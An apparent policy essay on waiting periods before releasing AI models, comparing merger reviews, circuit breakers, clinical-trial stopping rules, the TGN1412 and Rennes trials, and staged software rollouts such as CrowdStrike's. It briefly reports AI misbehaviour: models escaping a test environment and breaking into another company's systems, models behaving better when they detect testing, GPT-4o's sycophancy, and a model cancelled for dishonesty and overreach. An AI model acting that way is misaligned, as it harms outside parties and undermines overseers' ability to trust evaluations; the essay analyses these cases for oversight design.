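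The cancellation right also differs from a gun wait because a consumer who loses interest has to cancel the contract, whereas a gun buyer can simply not collect the gun. *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, by Harrison, describes research at Deakin University which found that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

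Reminders may help too. In Sovern's survey, 53% of sellers who gave only written notice of the right to cancel said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned it aloud. The sellers who mentioned it may have differed in other ways, but both results suggest that people reconsider more often when somebody asks them to.

### Waiting for a merger

The waiting period before a large American merger gives the government time to examine it. Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before the government had done so. If a court later found the merger unlawful, it was often unwilling to break up the combined company, so the harm to consumers could continue indefinitely. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to file information about a large deal with the FTC and the Department of Justice, and usually to wait 30 days before completing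 it. If the agency handling the deal needs more information, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied.

Most deals never reach that stage. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 deals that year. They opened an initial investigation into 189 of these (9.7%) and issued second requests in 41 (2.1%). Over the past ten years, the share with a second request has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%.

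The agencies took action against 18 mergers in 2025, all but two of them reported under the Act. They sued over five and settled five, while the companies abandoned four and restructured four. These are the agencies' own numbers, and they don't measure whether each intervention helped consumers. But they suggest that a wait can lead to a deal being challenged, changed or abandoned when somebody uses the time to examine it and has the power to act on the findings.

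The rule also lets companies ask the agencies to end the wait early, which can keep them from waiting after the inspection is done. In 2025 the agencies granted 265 of 911 requests. From 2022 to 2024 they granted only 8 of nearly 3,000, so thousands of companies waited the full 30 days whether or not anyone still had questions. Early release makes sense if the wait is for inspection, but it would defeat the purpose of a cooling-off period.

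Inspectors also need adequate information. The 30-day waiting period for mergers does not start until the companies have filed the required information, but the FTC considers its nearly 50-year-old form insufficient for modern mergers. It introduced a more demanding form in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later. An AI law that set the length of the waiting period but not what the developer must submit would have the same weakness from the start.

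A trigger can direct inspectors to the cases that need them most. Among mergers worth over $10 billion, 4 out of 19 led to a second request, about ten times the overall rate. An unexpected test score could help inspectors choose which AI models to examine, but only if models with surprising scores have more hidden problems than others.

### Trading halts

A waiting period can change behaviour before it begins. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far, to give traders time to calm down and absorb the news. Suppose trading stops for the day when an index falls 7%. Once it has fallen 6%, an investor who may need cash tomorrow has a reason to sell immediately. Others reason the same way, and their sales push the index down to the limit. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

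Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market where trading halts when prices reach a limit. As prices approach the limit, they swing more widely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen asked whether frequent pauses were necessary when the market was going through "a major fundamental shock". If prices are falling because of bad news rather than panic, the news will be just as bad when trading resumes.

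China's market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed prices from adjusting to new information, and contributed to more volatility and speculation. There is also some evidence of the magnet effect in individual stocks. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt.

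An AI developer could also rush to act before a wait. Suppose a 60-day wait on release begins when a model scores three standard deviations above its forecast. A checkpoint has reached 2.5, and the developer expects better elicitation to push it past 3. The developer can release the model now and do that testing later, or never. Traders push prices towards the limit, while a developer would try to keep its score below it, but both rules encourage people to act sooner and with less information. The problem is worse in one respect for AI, because the developer controls the measurement.

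Changing the trigger may help. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows that basing a trading halt on volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect. For AI, the simplest protection would be to fix the tests in advance and bar release until the developer has completed them. Another option is to make every major model wait, as every sufficiently large merger must, so that developers gain nothing by avoiding a high score.

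### Which kind of wait AI needs

The gun studies are the best evidence that delay alone can work, but they apply poorly to the release of a major AI model. Many people plan such a release over months, so impulse has little to do with it. If a person's anger halves every 12 hours, less than 0.1% of it remains after five days. A company's reasons for releasing a model would change little in that time, because it would still have customers and competitors.

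A surprising score may still cause a few days of excitement. Early claims about Claude Mythos Preview's research contributions, for example, shrank when Anthropic followed them up. A delay without that follow-up might not have changed them.

Mergers are a closer comparison. Like AI releases, they involve months of planning by many people and are hard to undo. A company can withdraw an AI model from its servers, but it cannot take back what users have already done with it. The case for an AI waiting period therefore rests mainly on inspection, and so depends on who inspects the model, what they can see and what they can do about it. During a merger wait, the inspector is an outside agency that can demand more information and go to court. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait has no comparable outside inspector, while Amodei's proposed law would at least let an agency extend the wait.

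The main counter-argument is that groups can also act on a kind of impulse. Once a company has announced a launch date and promised customers a new product, nobody wants to be the one to stop it. The launch can then go ahead even though few of those involved would choose it if starting afresh. On this view, a mandatory wait interrupts that momentum, much as a waiting period for gun purchases gives an angry buyer time to calm down.

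Research on consumers makes this kind of momentum plausible. Hoeppner's 2012 article, *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, considers how the wish to be consistent and to return favours can affect buyers who have a right to cancel. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* gives a related explanation, that people unconsciously defend a choice once they feel they own the result. These findings are about individuals, though, and a company with professional testers may behave differently. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its testers found specific faults.

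I think the counter-argument is right that momentum matters, but it does not show that delay reduces it. Anger fades if people do nothing, but commitment to a launch can grow during a wait because the company keeps signing up customers and preparing its marketing. Sixty more days of this could make the release harder to stop. To weaken the commitment, a rule would have to limit those preparations or force the company to decide again. For example, it could cancel any earlier approval when the wait begins and require a new one from someone not responsible for the launch. If nobody gave that approval by day 60, the model would stay unreleased.

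## What clinical trial stopping rules teach

Medical researchers have established rules for stopping a trial, even when there is momentum to continue. Before a large drug trial begins, they write down which results would justify stopping it, and people outside the research team usually examine the data as they come in. Researchers adopted these rules because a dramatic early result can be due to chance, a problem AI developers share.

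### Why repeated looks mislead

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or the usual one. They conventionally call a difference between the groups significant if one that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the new treatment makes no difference. The 5% figure holds only if they analyse the data once, at the end. If they analyse it at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a significant result rises to about 14% even if the treatment makes no difference. Five independent tests would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but each analysis includes all the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

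Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, show that a significant early result can disappear as a trial continues. They simulated a trial in which the treatment had no effect and every patient had a 30% chance of success. With 142 patients in each group, the difference between the groups was not significant. Adding one patient to each group made it significant, with 45 successes against 29. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were about two and a half times as large and the difference was nowhere near significant.

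Software companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a product and keep checking which is ahead. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated this and found that the rate of false findings rose above 8% with two checks and above 11% with four. An AI developer that tests every checkpoint of a model is also checking repeatedly, which adds to the false alarms it gets from tracking many benchmarks at once.

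### Three boundaries

The usual remedy is a stopping boundary, which sets a stricter limit for each look so that the chance of a false finding over the whole trial stays near 5%. The idea grew out of factory quality control. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, inspectors using Abraham Wald's wartime method were to continue testing until the answer was clear, which might never happen. Later statisticians fixed the maximum number of looks.

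The table gives the three best-known boundaries for five evenly spaced looks. Each entry is the number of standard deviations from "no effect" that the result must reach, with the corresponding significance level in brackets.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 4.56 (0.0005%) | 3.29 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 3.23 (0.13%) | 3.29 (0.1%) |
| 3 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.63 (0.8%) | 3.29 (0.1%) |
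| 4 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.28 (2.3%) | 3.29 (0.1%) |
| 5 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.04 (4.1%) | 1.96 (5%) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest to stop at the first look, but a trial that runs to the end must then meet a much stricter limit than the usual 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is almost impossible to cross at first and ends close to 5%. Haybittle and Peto's, the simplest, requires overwhelming evidence at every look before the last and then applies the ordinary test, which raises the overall chance of a false finding slightly, to 5.4% at most.

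These boundaries assume that researchers know in advance when they will look at the data. Alpha spending relaxes this assumption. Alpha is the accepted chance of a false finding, and researchers decide beforehand how much of it they may have used by the time a quarter or half of the data is in. If a look happens slightly late, its limit changes slightly.

Ciolino and colleagues describe how a Brazilian trial of surgery to remove blood clots after a stroke used this method. The researchers planned to stop after a quarter of the patients if the one-sided p-value was below 1.25%. It was 0.4%, so they stopped enrollment at 221 of the planned 690 patients.

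### Who looks, and what they look for

Researchers who want a treatment to succeed are poorly placed to judge its early results. Large trials therefore often have a data and safety monitoring board of outside experts. The board and one statistician see the interim results for each treatment group, while the research team receives only a recommendation, such as to continue, change or stop the trial. At OpenAI, by contrast, a group of company leaders reviews surprising scores.

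Ciolino and colleagues advise boards not to treat the boundaries as binding, because other evidence may matter. For example, a result just over the boundary might conflict with a larger trial published the week before. This counts somewhat against a compulsory wait after a surprising score, since even in medicine, crossing a boundary usually starts a discussion rather than automatically stopping the trial. But the board members who discuss it did not design the treatment, and an AI developer that adopted the boundaries without a similar board would lose much of the protection.

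Trial monitoring boards often need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Stopping early for benefit changes how doctors treat future patients, so a mistake can affect many people. Stopping for harm protects people taking the drug now, and it would be wrong to keep harming them to reach a conventional level of proof. If missing a real harm is nine times as bad as stopping a safe trial by mistake, the board should stop once the probability of harm passes 1 in 10.

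How much harm a board should accept also depends on the likely benefit. The sponsor of a trial of atabecestat, a drug meant to delay Alzheimer's disease, had planned for 1,650 participants but stopped after 557 because of signs of liver damage. The final analysis also found that the drug had worsened participants' thinking within three months.

An unexpectedly high AI score is evidence that a model is both more useful and more dangerous. Clinical trial practice suggests using different standards of evidence for benefit and harm. Moderate evidence of danger should be enough to start extra precautions, while a developer that wants to release early because the model looks so good should need much stronger evidence.

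### Why the first surprising score is probably too high

A stopping boundary limits how often a useless treatment passes, but it does not make the early estimate of the benefit accurate. Trials stop when the results look unusually good, which is partly due to luck. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. The median reported reduction in risk was 47%, and the trials with the fewest recorded events reported the largest effects. Luck would produce this pattern because it affects small samples more.

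A follow-up study tested this by comparing trials that stopped early with completed trials of the same question. Its protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, describes the concern that researchers may stop a trial when the measured effect is at a "random high". Bassler and colleagues published the results in 2010, covering 91 trials that had stopped early and 424 that had not. On average, the relative risk in the early-stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If completed trials found that a treatment cut risk by 20%, a typical early-stopped trial would have reported a cut of about 43% (1 − 0.8 × 0.71). Trials with a formal stopping rule overstated the benefit about as much as trials without one.

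The comparison probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. If trials with lucky early results stop, the completed trials are disproportionately unlucky, and their estimates may be too low. But stopping early for such results certainly biases the stopped trials' estimates upward.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a model that scores 159 after a forecast of 150 with a standard deviation of 3. That spread combines uncertainty about the model's real ability with noise in the test. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 2.4 and test noise has one of 1.8, which combine to 3 (√(2.4² + 1.8²)). Then 64% of the variance comes from ability, so the best estimate of the model's real ability is 0.64 × 9, or about 5.8 points, above the forecast. If the developer repeats the test with fresh questions, it should expect a score near 156.

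The developer should therefore measure again before announcing a jump, and keep the model's use restricted until it has done so. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it replaced software flaws the model might already have known with recent ones, and the jump remained. The second score can also be higher. When Anthropic corrected the hardware in one test, Claude Mythos Preview's result rose by almost half. Better elicitation can raise a score too. So a surprising score probably overstates how well the model does on that test under those conditions, but it may still understate what the model can do with better tools.

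### TGN1412: ten minutes between volunteers

Monitoring boards mostly oversee large trials, where a treatment has already passed some tests in people. The closest medical parallel to a model's first internal use is a drug's first trial in people. Two of these first trials went badly wrong, and both led to official inquiries.

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. On 13 March 2006, Parexel tested it on eight healthy volunteers in a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London, on behalf of the German developer TeGenero. Six received the drug and two a placebo. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), staff started the first volunteer at 8:00 am and another every ten minutes. The sixth dose of the drug began at 9:00.

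Symptoms took one to two hours to appear, and by the time the first volunteer showed any, all six had received the drug. They all suffered a cytokine release storm, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory signals, and were moved to critical care 12 to 16 hours after their doses.

The developer had considered this reaction and rated the risk as low. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. But an antibody can be so specific to its human target that it does little in an animal, and then animal tests are a poor guide to its effects in people. AI developers face a similar problem when their tests do not resemble real work, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

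Staff could have prevented most of this harm without knowing in advance that the drug was dangerous. If they had waited a few hours after dosing the first volunteer, the other five would probably have escaped it. Ten minutes was too short because the reaction took longer than that to appear.

### BIA 10-2474: the morning after

The Rennes trial had a longer gap between decisions, and staff did not use it. The contractor Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug developed by the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's natural cannabis-like substances. Earlier groups had taken up to 20 mg a day for ten days. On 6 January 2016, eight volunteers began the next stage, six on 50 mg a day and two on a placebo.

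On the evening of the fifth day, one of the volunteers went to hospital with neurological symptoms. *Note d'étape* (D'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), the interim report of the French government's inquiry, reconstructed what followed. At 8:40 pm, the doctor on call told the colleague who would give the next morning's doses. At about 8 am, the other seven volunteers received their sixth dose. At around 9 am, a Biotrial doctor telephoned the hospital to ask how the man was.

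The volunteer had deteriorated overnight, and he died on 17 January. Four others developed serious neurological problems. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected him to come back and that the hospital had not called. One said that nobody had asked themselves the question ("Personne ne s'est posé la question"). None of Biotrial's many written procedures covered this situation.

The final report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), identified three major failings. Biotrial had not found out about the volunteer's condition before continuing or asked the others to renew their consent, and the companies had not informed the regulator promptly. According to *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action* in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, Biotrial rejected the findings and accused the inspectors of pressuring its staff. However,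 the timing of the sixth dose comes from Biotrial's own chronology. If its staff had waited an hour and made one telephone call, they would have had a strong reason to stop.

The trial did have a stopping rule, but a very weak one. Bird, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the protocol advised against raising the dose only if at least four people in a group had the same severe reaction to the drug. Only six people in each group took it. If each of them had an independent 50% chance of that reaction, the chance of at least four cases would be 22/64, or about 34%, so the rule would miss such a drug about two times in three. A rule that required only one case would miss it less than 2% of the time.

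The rule also applied only to the next, higher dose. The protocol did not say when to stop giving the current dose to the same group. An AI rule could easily have the same gap. For example, it might bar training a more capable successor after an incident but let staff continue using the model that caused it.

The companies also left time between dose groups, but not enough to get the evidence people needed. Bird and colleagues note that 18 days separated the 20 mg group from the 50 mg group, too few to analyze how the 20 mg group's bodies had processed the drug. The companies went ahead using results from the group before the 20 mg one. An AI waiting period could likewise end while the most informative test was still running.

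The safety committee also lacked independence, because its members came from Bial and Biotrial and had a stake in continuing the trial. When two volunteers in the 10 mg group had vision problems, the committee judged the problems unrelated to the drug, perhaps correctly.

### Staggered dosing and clinical holds

After the London trial, the British government's expert group recommended giving a high-risk new drug to one person first and then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. European regulators issued a guideline on first-in-human trials the following year, but Bird and colleagues say its provisions on how long to wait between volunteers were weakened during consultation. Regulators revised the guideline after the Rennes trial, and the new version came into force in February 2018, according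 to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

A common design begins with a "sentinel" pair, one person on the drug and one on a placebo. A lone first volunteer in London would have had a one in four chance of receiving the placebo, in which case waiting would have revealed nothing about the drug. The Rennes trial dosed a sentinel pair 24 hours before the others, but only at its first and lowest dose.

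Even dosing a pair first at 50 mg might not have helped much. The first man fell ill on day five. If he had started a day before the rest and staff had stopped immediately, the others would have had four doses instead of six. Protecting them fully would have required a head start of about five days. A 14-day restriction on a model has the same limitation if the fault takes a month of use to appear.

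The FDA can enforce these precautions with a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. One ground for a hold, according to the FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold*, is a plan like the London trial's to dose everyone at once with a product that could cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

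Under the FDA's *SOPP 8201*, an application to begin testing a new drug in people takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold. A hold has no expiry date. The sponsor has to answer every problem the FDA has listed, the agency then has 30 days to review the answer, and the trial can proceed only if the agency is satisfied. American drug regulation thus combines a fixed wait, which guarantees time for inspection, with a hold that lasts until any problems are resolved. Most of the AI proposals of 2026 include only a fixed wait or only a conditional hold.

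Holds can set back people who have done nothing wrong. After the death in Rennes, the FDA stopped all trials of drugs that block FAAH. One trial, described in *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*, was testing a different company's drug for social anxiety and was paused from January to December 2016. American and European regulators took nearly 18 months to conclude that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people had taken other drugs of this type without similar injuries.

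In hindsight, the other trials could have continued, but nobody knew that in March 2016, when a 60-day wait would have expired. A regulator that held back every AI model resembling one with a dangerous fault might also have to decide whether to release them before knowing if they shared the fault, probably with less information about what the models had in common.

### Testing five checkpoints

An AI developer could use the stopping boundaries from clinical trials almost unchanged. Suppose it plans to test five checkpoints, two weeks apart, and records a forecast for each. After each test, it adds up the differences between the results and forecasts so far, measured in standard deviations, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of checkpoints tested. If the forecasts are sound and their errors are independent, this figure behaves like the accumulating result of a clinical trial.

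The developer counts only upward surprises. With an unchanging limit of 1.96, it would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm at some point in the training run. Each of the three boundaries brings this down to about 2.5%. In this invented run, the model beats every forecast, but only moderately after the first:

| Checkpoint | Above its own forecast | Combined result | First limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
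| 1 | 2.1 | 2.10 | Unchanging limit of 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.47 | Pocock (2.41) |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.54 | None |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.70 | O'Brien–Fleming (2.28) |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.95 | Haybittle–Peto (1.96) |

Pocock's boundary gives the developer six weeks' notice before the final checkpoint, O'Brien and Fleming's gives two, and Haybittle and Peto's gives none. The last two are popular in medicine because they make it hard to declare success early, but that is mostly a drawback in a safety trigger. For example, a score four standard deviations above forecast at the first checkpoint would not cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, although any sensible developer would want to investigate it.

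Pocock's boundary therefore seems the best starting point. A developer could also use two limits. Crossing 1.96 would require it to repeat the test with fresh questions, which takes little effort, and crossing 2.41 would start the waiting period. In the example, the developer would repeat the test after the first checkpoint and start the wait after the second.

However, the calculation assumes independent errors, which are unlikely among checkpoints from one training run. If the developer underestimated the effect of its new training data, every checkpoint will beat its forecast for the same reason. Five results, each 1.5 standard deviations above forecast, give a combined result of 3.35 if treated as independent, which looks like overwhelming evidence. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the five results amount to one miss of 1.5. The developer would have to estimate the correlation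 from past training runs, and few developers have enough of those to do it well.

A drug company wants its trial to cross the boundary for benefit and may be tempted to take extra looks at the data, whereas an AI developer that wants to avoid a wait would prefer to test less often or use easier tests. Fixing the plan in advance helps prevent both problems, but for AI the plan also has to require a minimum amount of testing, and somebody outside the development team should see the results.

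### How a model differs from a medicine

A trial's control group shows what would have happened without the drug. If liver problems are equally common in both groups, the drug is probably not the cause. A developer has no control group for a surprising capability jump, so it has to compare the model with a forecast, which may be wrong. It can create one to study the model's conduct, by randomly assigning staff tasks to the new model and its predecessor. A difference in reckless actions would then be good evidence about the new model.

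Patients react largely independently of one another, so 200 patients provide much more information than 20. Sessions with one model are less independent. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 sessions, 50 on each of 20 kinds of task, and problems within a kind of task have a correlation of 0.3. The sessions provide only as much information as about 64 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3)). Adding kinds of task would help more than adding sessions of the same kind.

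A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, which a drug cannot do. Good results during a waiting period may therefore be less reassuring than an equally long run of good results from a drug.

The most serious difference is that an AI model can harm people outside the trial. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, and staff know who they are and can usually stop the dosing. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July, they broke into the systems of another company, which had not agreed to take part. If a model can reach the internet, starting with one user does not limit the harm to that user. Starting with a small group is a safeguard for a drug, but an AI model also needs secure isolation.

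## What staged software releases teach

Software companies also release updates to a small group of users first, usually on systems where they can undo a bad update within hours. Their experience is relevant to premise 4, that a wait would catch enough of the problems, because some faults appear only when people use a product. In a staged rollout, companies find these faults by letting a few people use the product early.

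### How a staged rollout works

Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the small first group the "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Everyone else is the control group and keeps the old version. Google compares the two groups over the same hours, because comparing Monday with Sunday would mix up the effects of the update and the weekend.

Suppose a new version, called the canary, fails 20% of the time and receives 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which staff could easily mistake for noise. If they look at the canary separately, they see 20% failures against almost none in the control group, which runs the old version. Google advises using no more than about a dozen measurements. Each needs its own limit, and if false alarms come too often, staff start to ignore the process.

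AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, first updates a single machine or similar unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in one region. The system then waits at least an hour before updating more machines there. It waits at least 12 hours after finishing the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. The first region gets few requests, which limits the damage from a faulty update, and the second gets many, so customers are likely to use every part of the new code. An update typically reaches all regions in four or five business days. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the old version, often before the engineer on call has begun to investigate.

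These waits, called soak time, give slow faults time to appear. AWS also requires a minimum amount of use during the soak, for example 100 requests of a particular kind. On Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the soak has to be long enough to cover different kinds of customer. Office workers may come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a three-hour soak could miss one group. A central policy at Microsoft sets the minimum times, and the developers of an update cannot shorten them on their own. Both companies make rare exceptions for urgent fixes, and AWS has its most senior engineers review each one.

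Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a simpler schedule for app makers. Automatic updates reach 1% of users on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next six days. The developer can pause the release for up to 30 days in total, but otherwise it widens every day, so it can reach everyone without anybody looking at the results.

Staged rollouts also miss many incidents. According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation company Waze estimated that staged rollouts can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice.

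### How much use it takes to find a fault

If a fault appears with probability p in each use of a model, independently of other uses, the chance that it never appears in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of missing it in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a developer needs (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. For a fault that appears in 1 of 10,000 sessions, that is about 30,000 sessions. After only 10,000, the developer would still have a 37% chance of missing it.

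Doctors use the same rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n operations could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. Likewise, if 30,000 sessions pass without a fault, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults more common than about 1 in 10,000. Drug regulators use this limit too, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is, so the limit should not be read as an estimate of the true rate.

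The table applies the rule to an invented AI product with a million sessions a day.

| Fault appears once in | Sessions needed | Time with 1% of users | Time with 10% | Time with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions | 300 | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 10,000 sessions | 30,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1,000,000 sessions | 3 million | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |

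If nobody uses the model for a month, n is 0, and the formula gives a zero chance of finding the fault, whatever its probability. Staff could still inspect the system and find faults that can be detected without anyone using it.

A small group needs as many sessions as the full user base to reveal a fault, but starting small means fewer sessions go wrong while the developer reacts. The fault in the middle row appears 100 times a day when everyone uses the product and once a day when only 1% of users do. If the developer needs two days to recognise the fault and restore the old version, about 200 sessions go wrong with a full release and about 2 with the 1% release.

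The formula also assumes that somebody notices the fault whenever it appears. If the developer's monitors detect only one case in ten, the developer needs 300,000 sessions, and no number is enough if the monitors never detect it.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent them a small file describing new attack techniques, and computers that loaded the file crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected about 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The number of Windows computers online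 with CrowdStrike's software did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 pieces of information the files could refer to and the 20 the software supplied. Earlier files and the company's tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. When the new file required a specific value, the software tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed.

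The mismatch had been on customers' computers since 28 February. Four files of this type had worked normally in March and April, and CrowdStrike gave their success as one reason for trusting the next one. In the formula, p was zero for 142 days because nobody used the broken part, and then it jumped to almost one. More soak time before July would not have exposed the mismatch. An AI model could likewise pass a long waiting period with a fault in, say, how it handles a tool that nobody has connected yet.

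Sending the file to a small group first would have revealed the problem almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers and checked them before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, but it treated these files as configuration data and sent them to everyone. An AI developer could make the same distinction between a new model and a change to an existing model's instructions or tools. A rule that covers only new models would still let those changes go out to everyone at once.

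The case also offers some support for a wait. CrowdStrike could have found the mismatch without involving any users by checking that the two numbers agreed, and its engineers wrote such a check on the day of the crash. But they had not thought to write one in the almost five months before the crash.

After the crash, CrowdStrike added staged releases and soak time for these files. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, acknowledged that its own global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025 followed faulty configuration changes that reached its whole network within seconds. By May 2026, it had moved most such changes to gradual release, and one of its systems now updates free customers first.

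CrowdStrike had reason to hurry because customers without the latest file are less protected against new attacks. Microsoft faces the same pressure with its security product, which can receive several updates a day. According to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, the company keeps these fast updates out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that an error is less likely to crash the computer. An AI developer that needs to move quickly could similarly release a model early but restrict what it can do, such as by withholding internet access.

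### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI first tried an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on a small group, and the trial made the company more confident in a faulty model. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

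OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic model update after trying it on a small number of users. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also measured users' ratings, among other things, so the update did well on a measure it had been partly trained to improve. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

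Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

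Keeping the update at 1% for another month would probably not have helped much, because the measurements would have stayed favourable. Wider use exposed the problem within days, when OpenAI looked beyond its test scores. A wait would have helped only if somebody had used the time to follow up the testers' unease, for example by writing a test for flattery. A rule about surprising capability jumps would not have required a wait anyway, since OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update.

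OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good, and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers in some cases. In 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and overreach that its testers had found, which is consistent with that promise.

### Limited release instead of a wait

If use reveals faults, barring use delays their discovery. The invented product described earlier has a fault in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and its developer needs two days to react. If the developer keeps the model from all users for 30 days and releases it to everyone on day 31, about 200 sessions go wrong before it restores the old version. If it instead releases the model to 1% of users for those 30 days, the fault will probably appear in the first few days. About three sessions go wrong, and the developer has most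 of a month to repair the model before everyone gets it. On these numbers, the limited release is safer than the wait and doesn't delay full release any further.

Supporters of a wait can reply that testers could supply the missing sessions. By the formula, OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra would have had a 99.5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 tasks, but only if the fault is as likely in the simulation as in real work. Google has found that artificial traffic covers a program's code well but is poor at reproducing the situations that build up as real people use it. Google also describes testing a new version on copies of live requests and discarding its answers, so users are not affected. This works less well when one step changes the next, as when an AI agent spends hours on a task.

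The argument is therefore strong against an idle wait but weaker if the wait is used for realistic testing. It also depends on the developer being able to undo the release and on the first few failures being tolerable. Both conditions hold for most software but may not hold for a very capable model.

### When a small first group is not safe

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it, and they cannot then restore the old version on other people's computers. They could still stage the release by offering the model through their own servers for several weeks before publishing the weights. This would give them time to find problems while they can still reverse the release.

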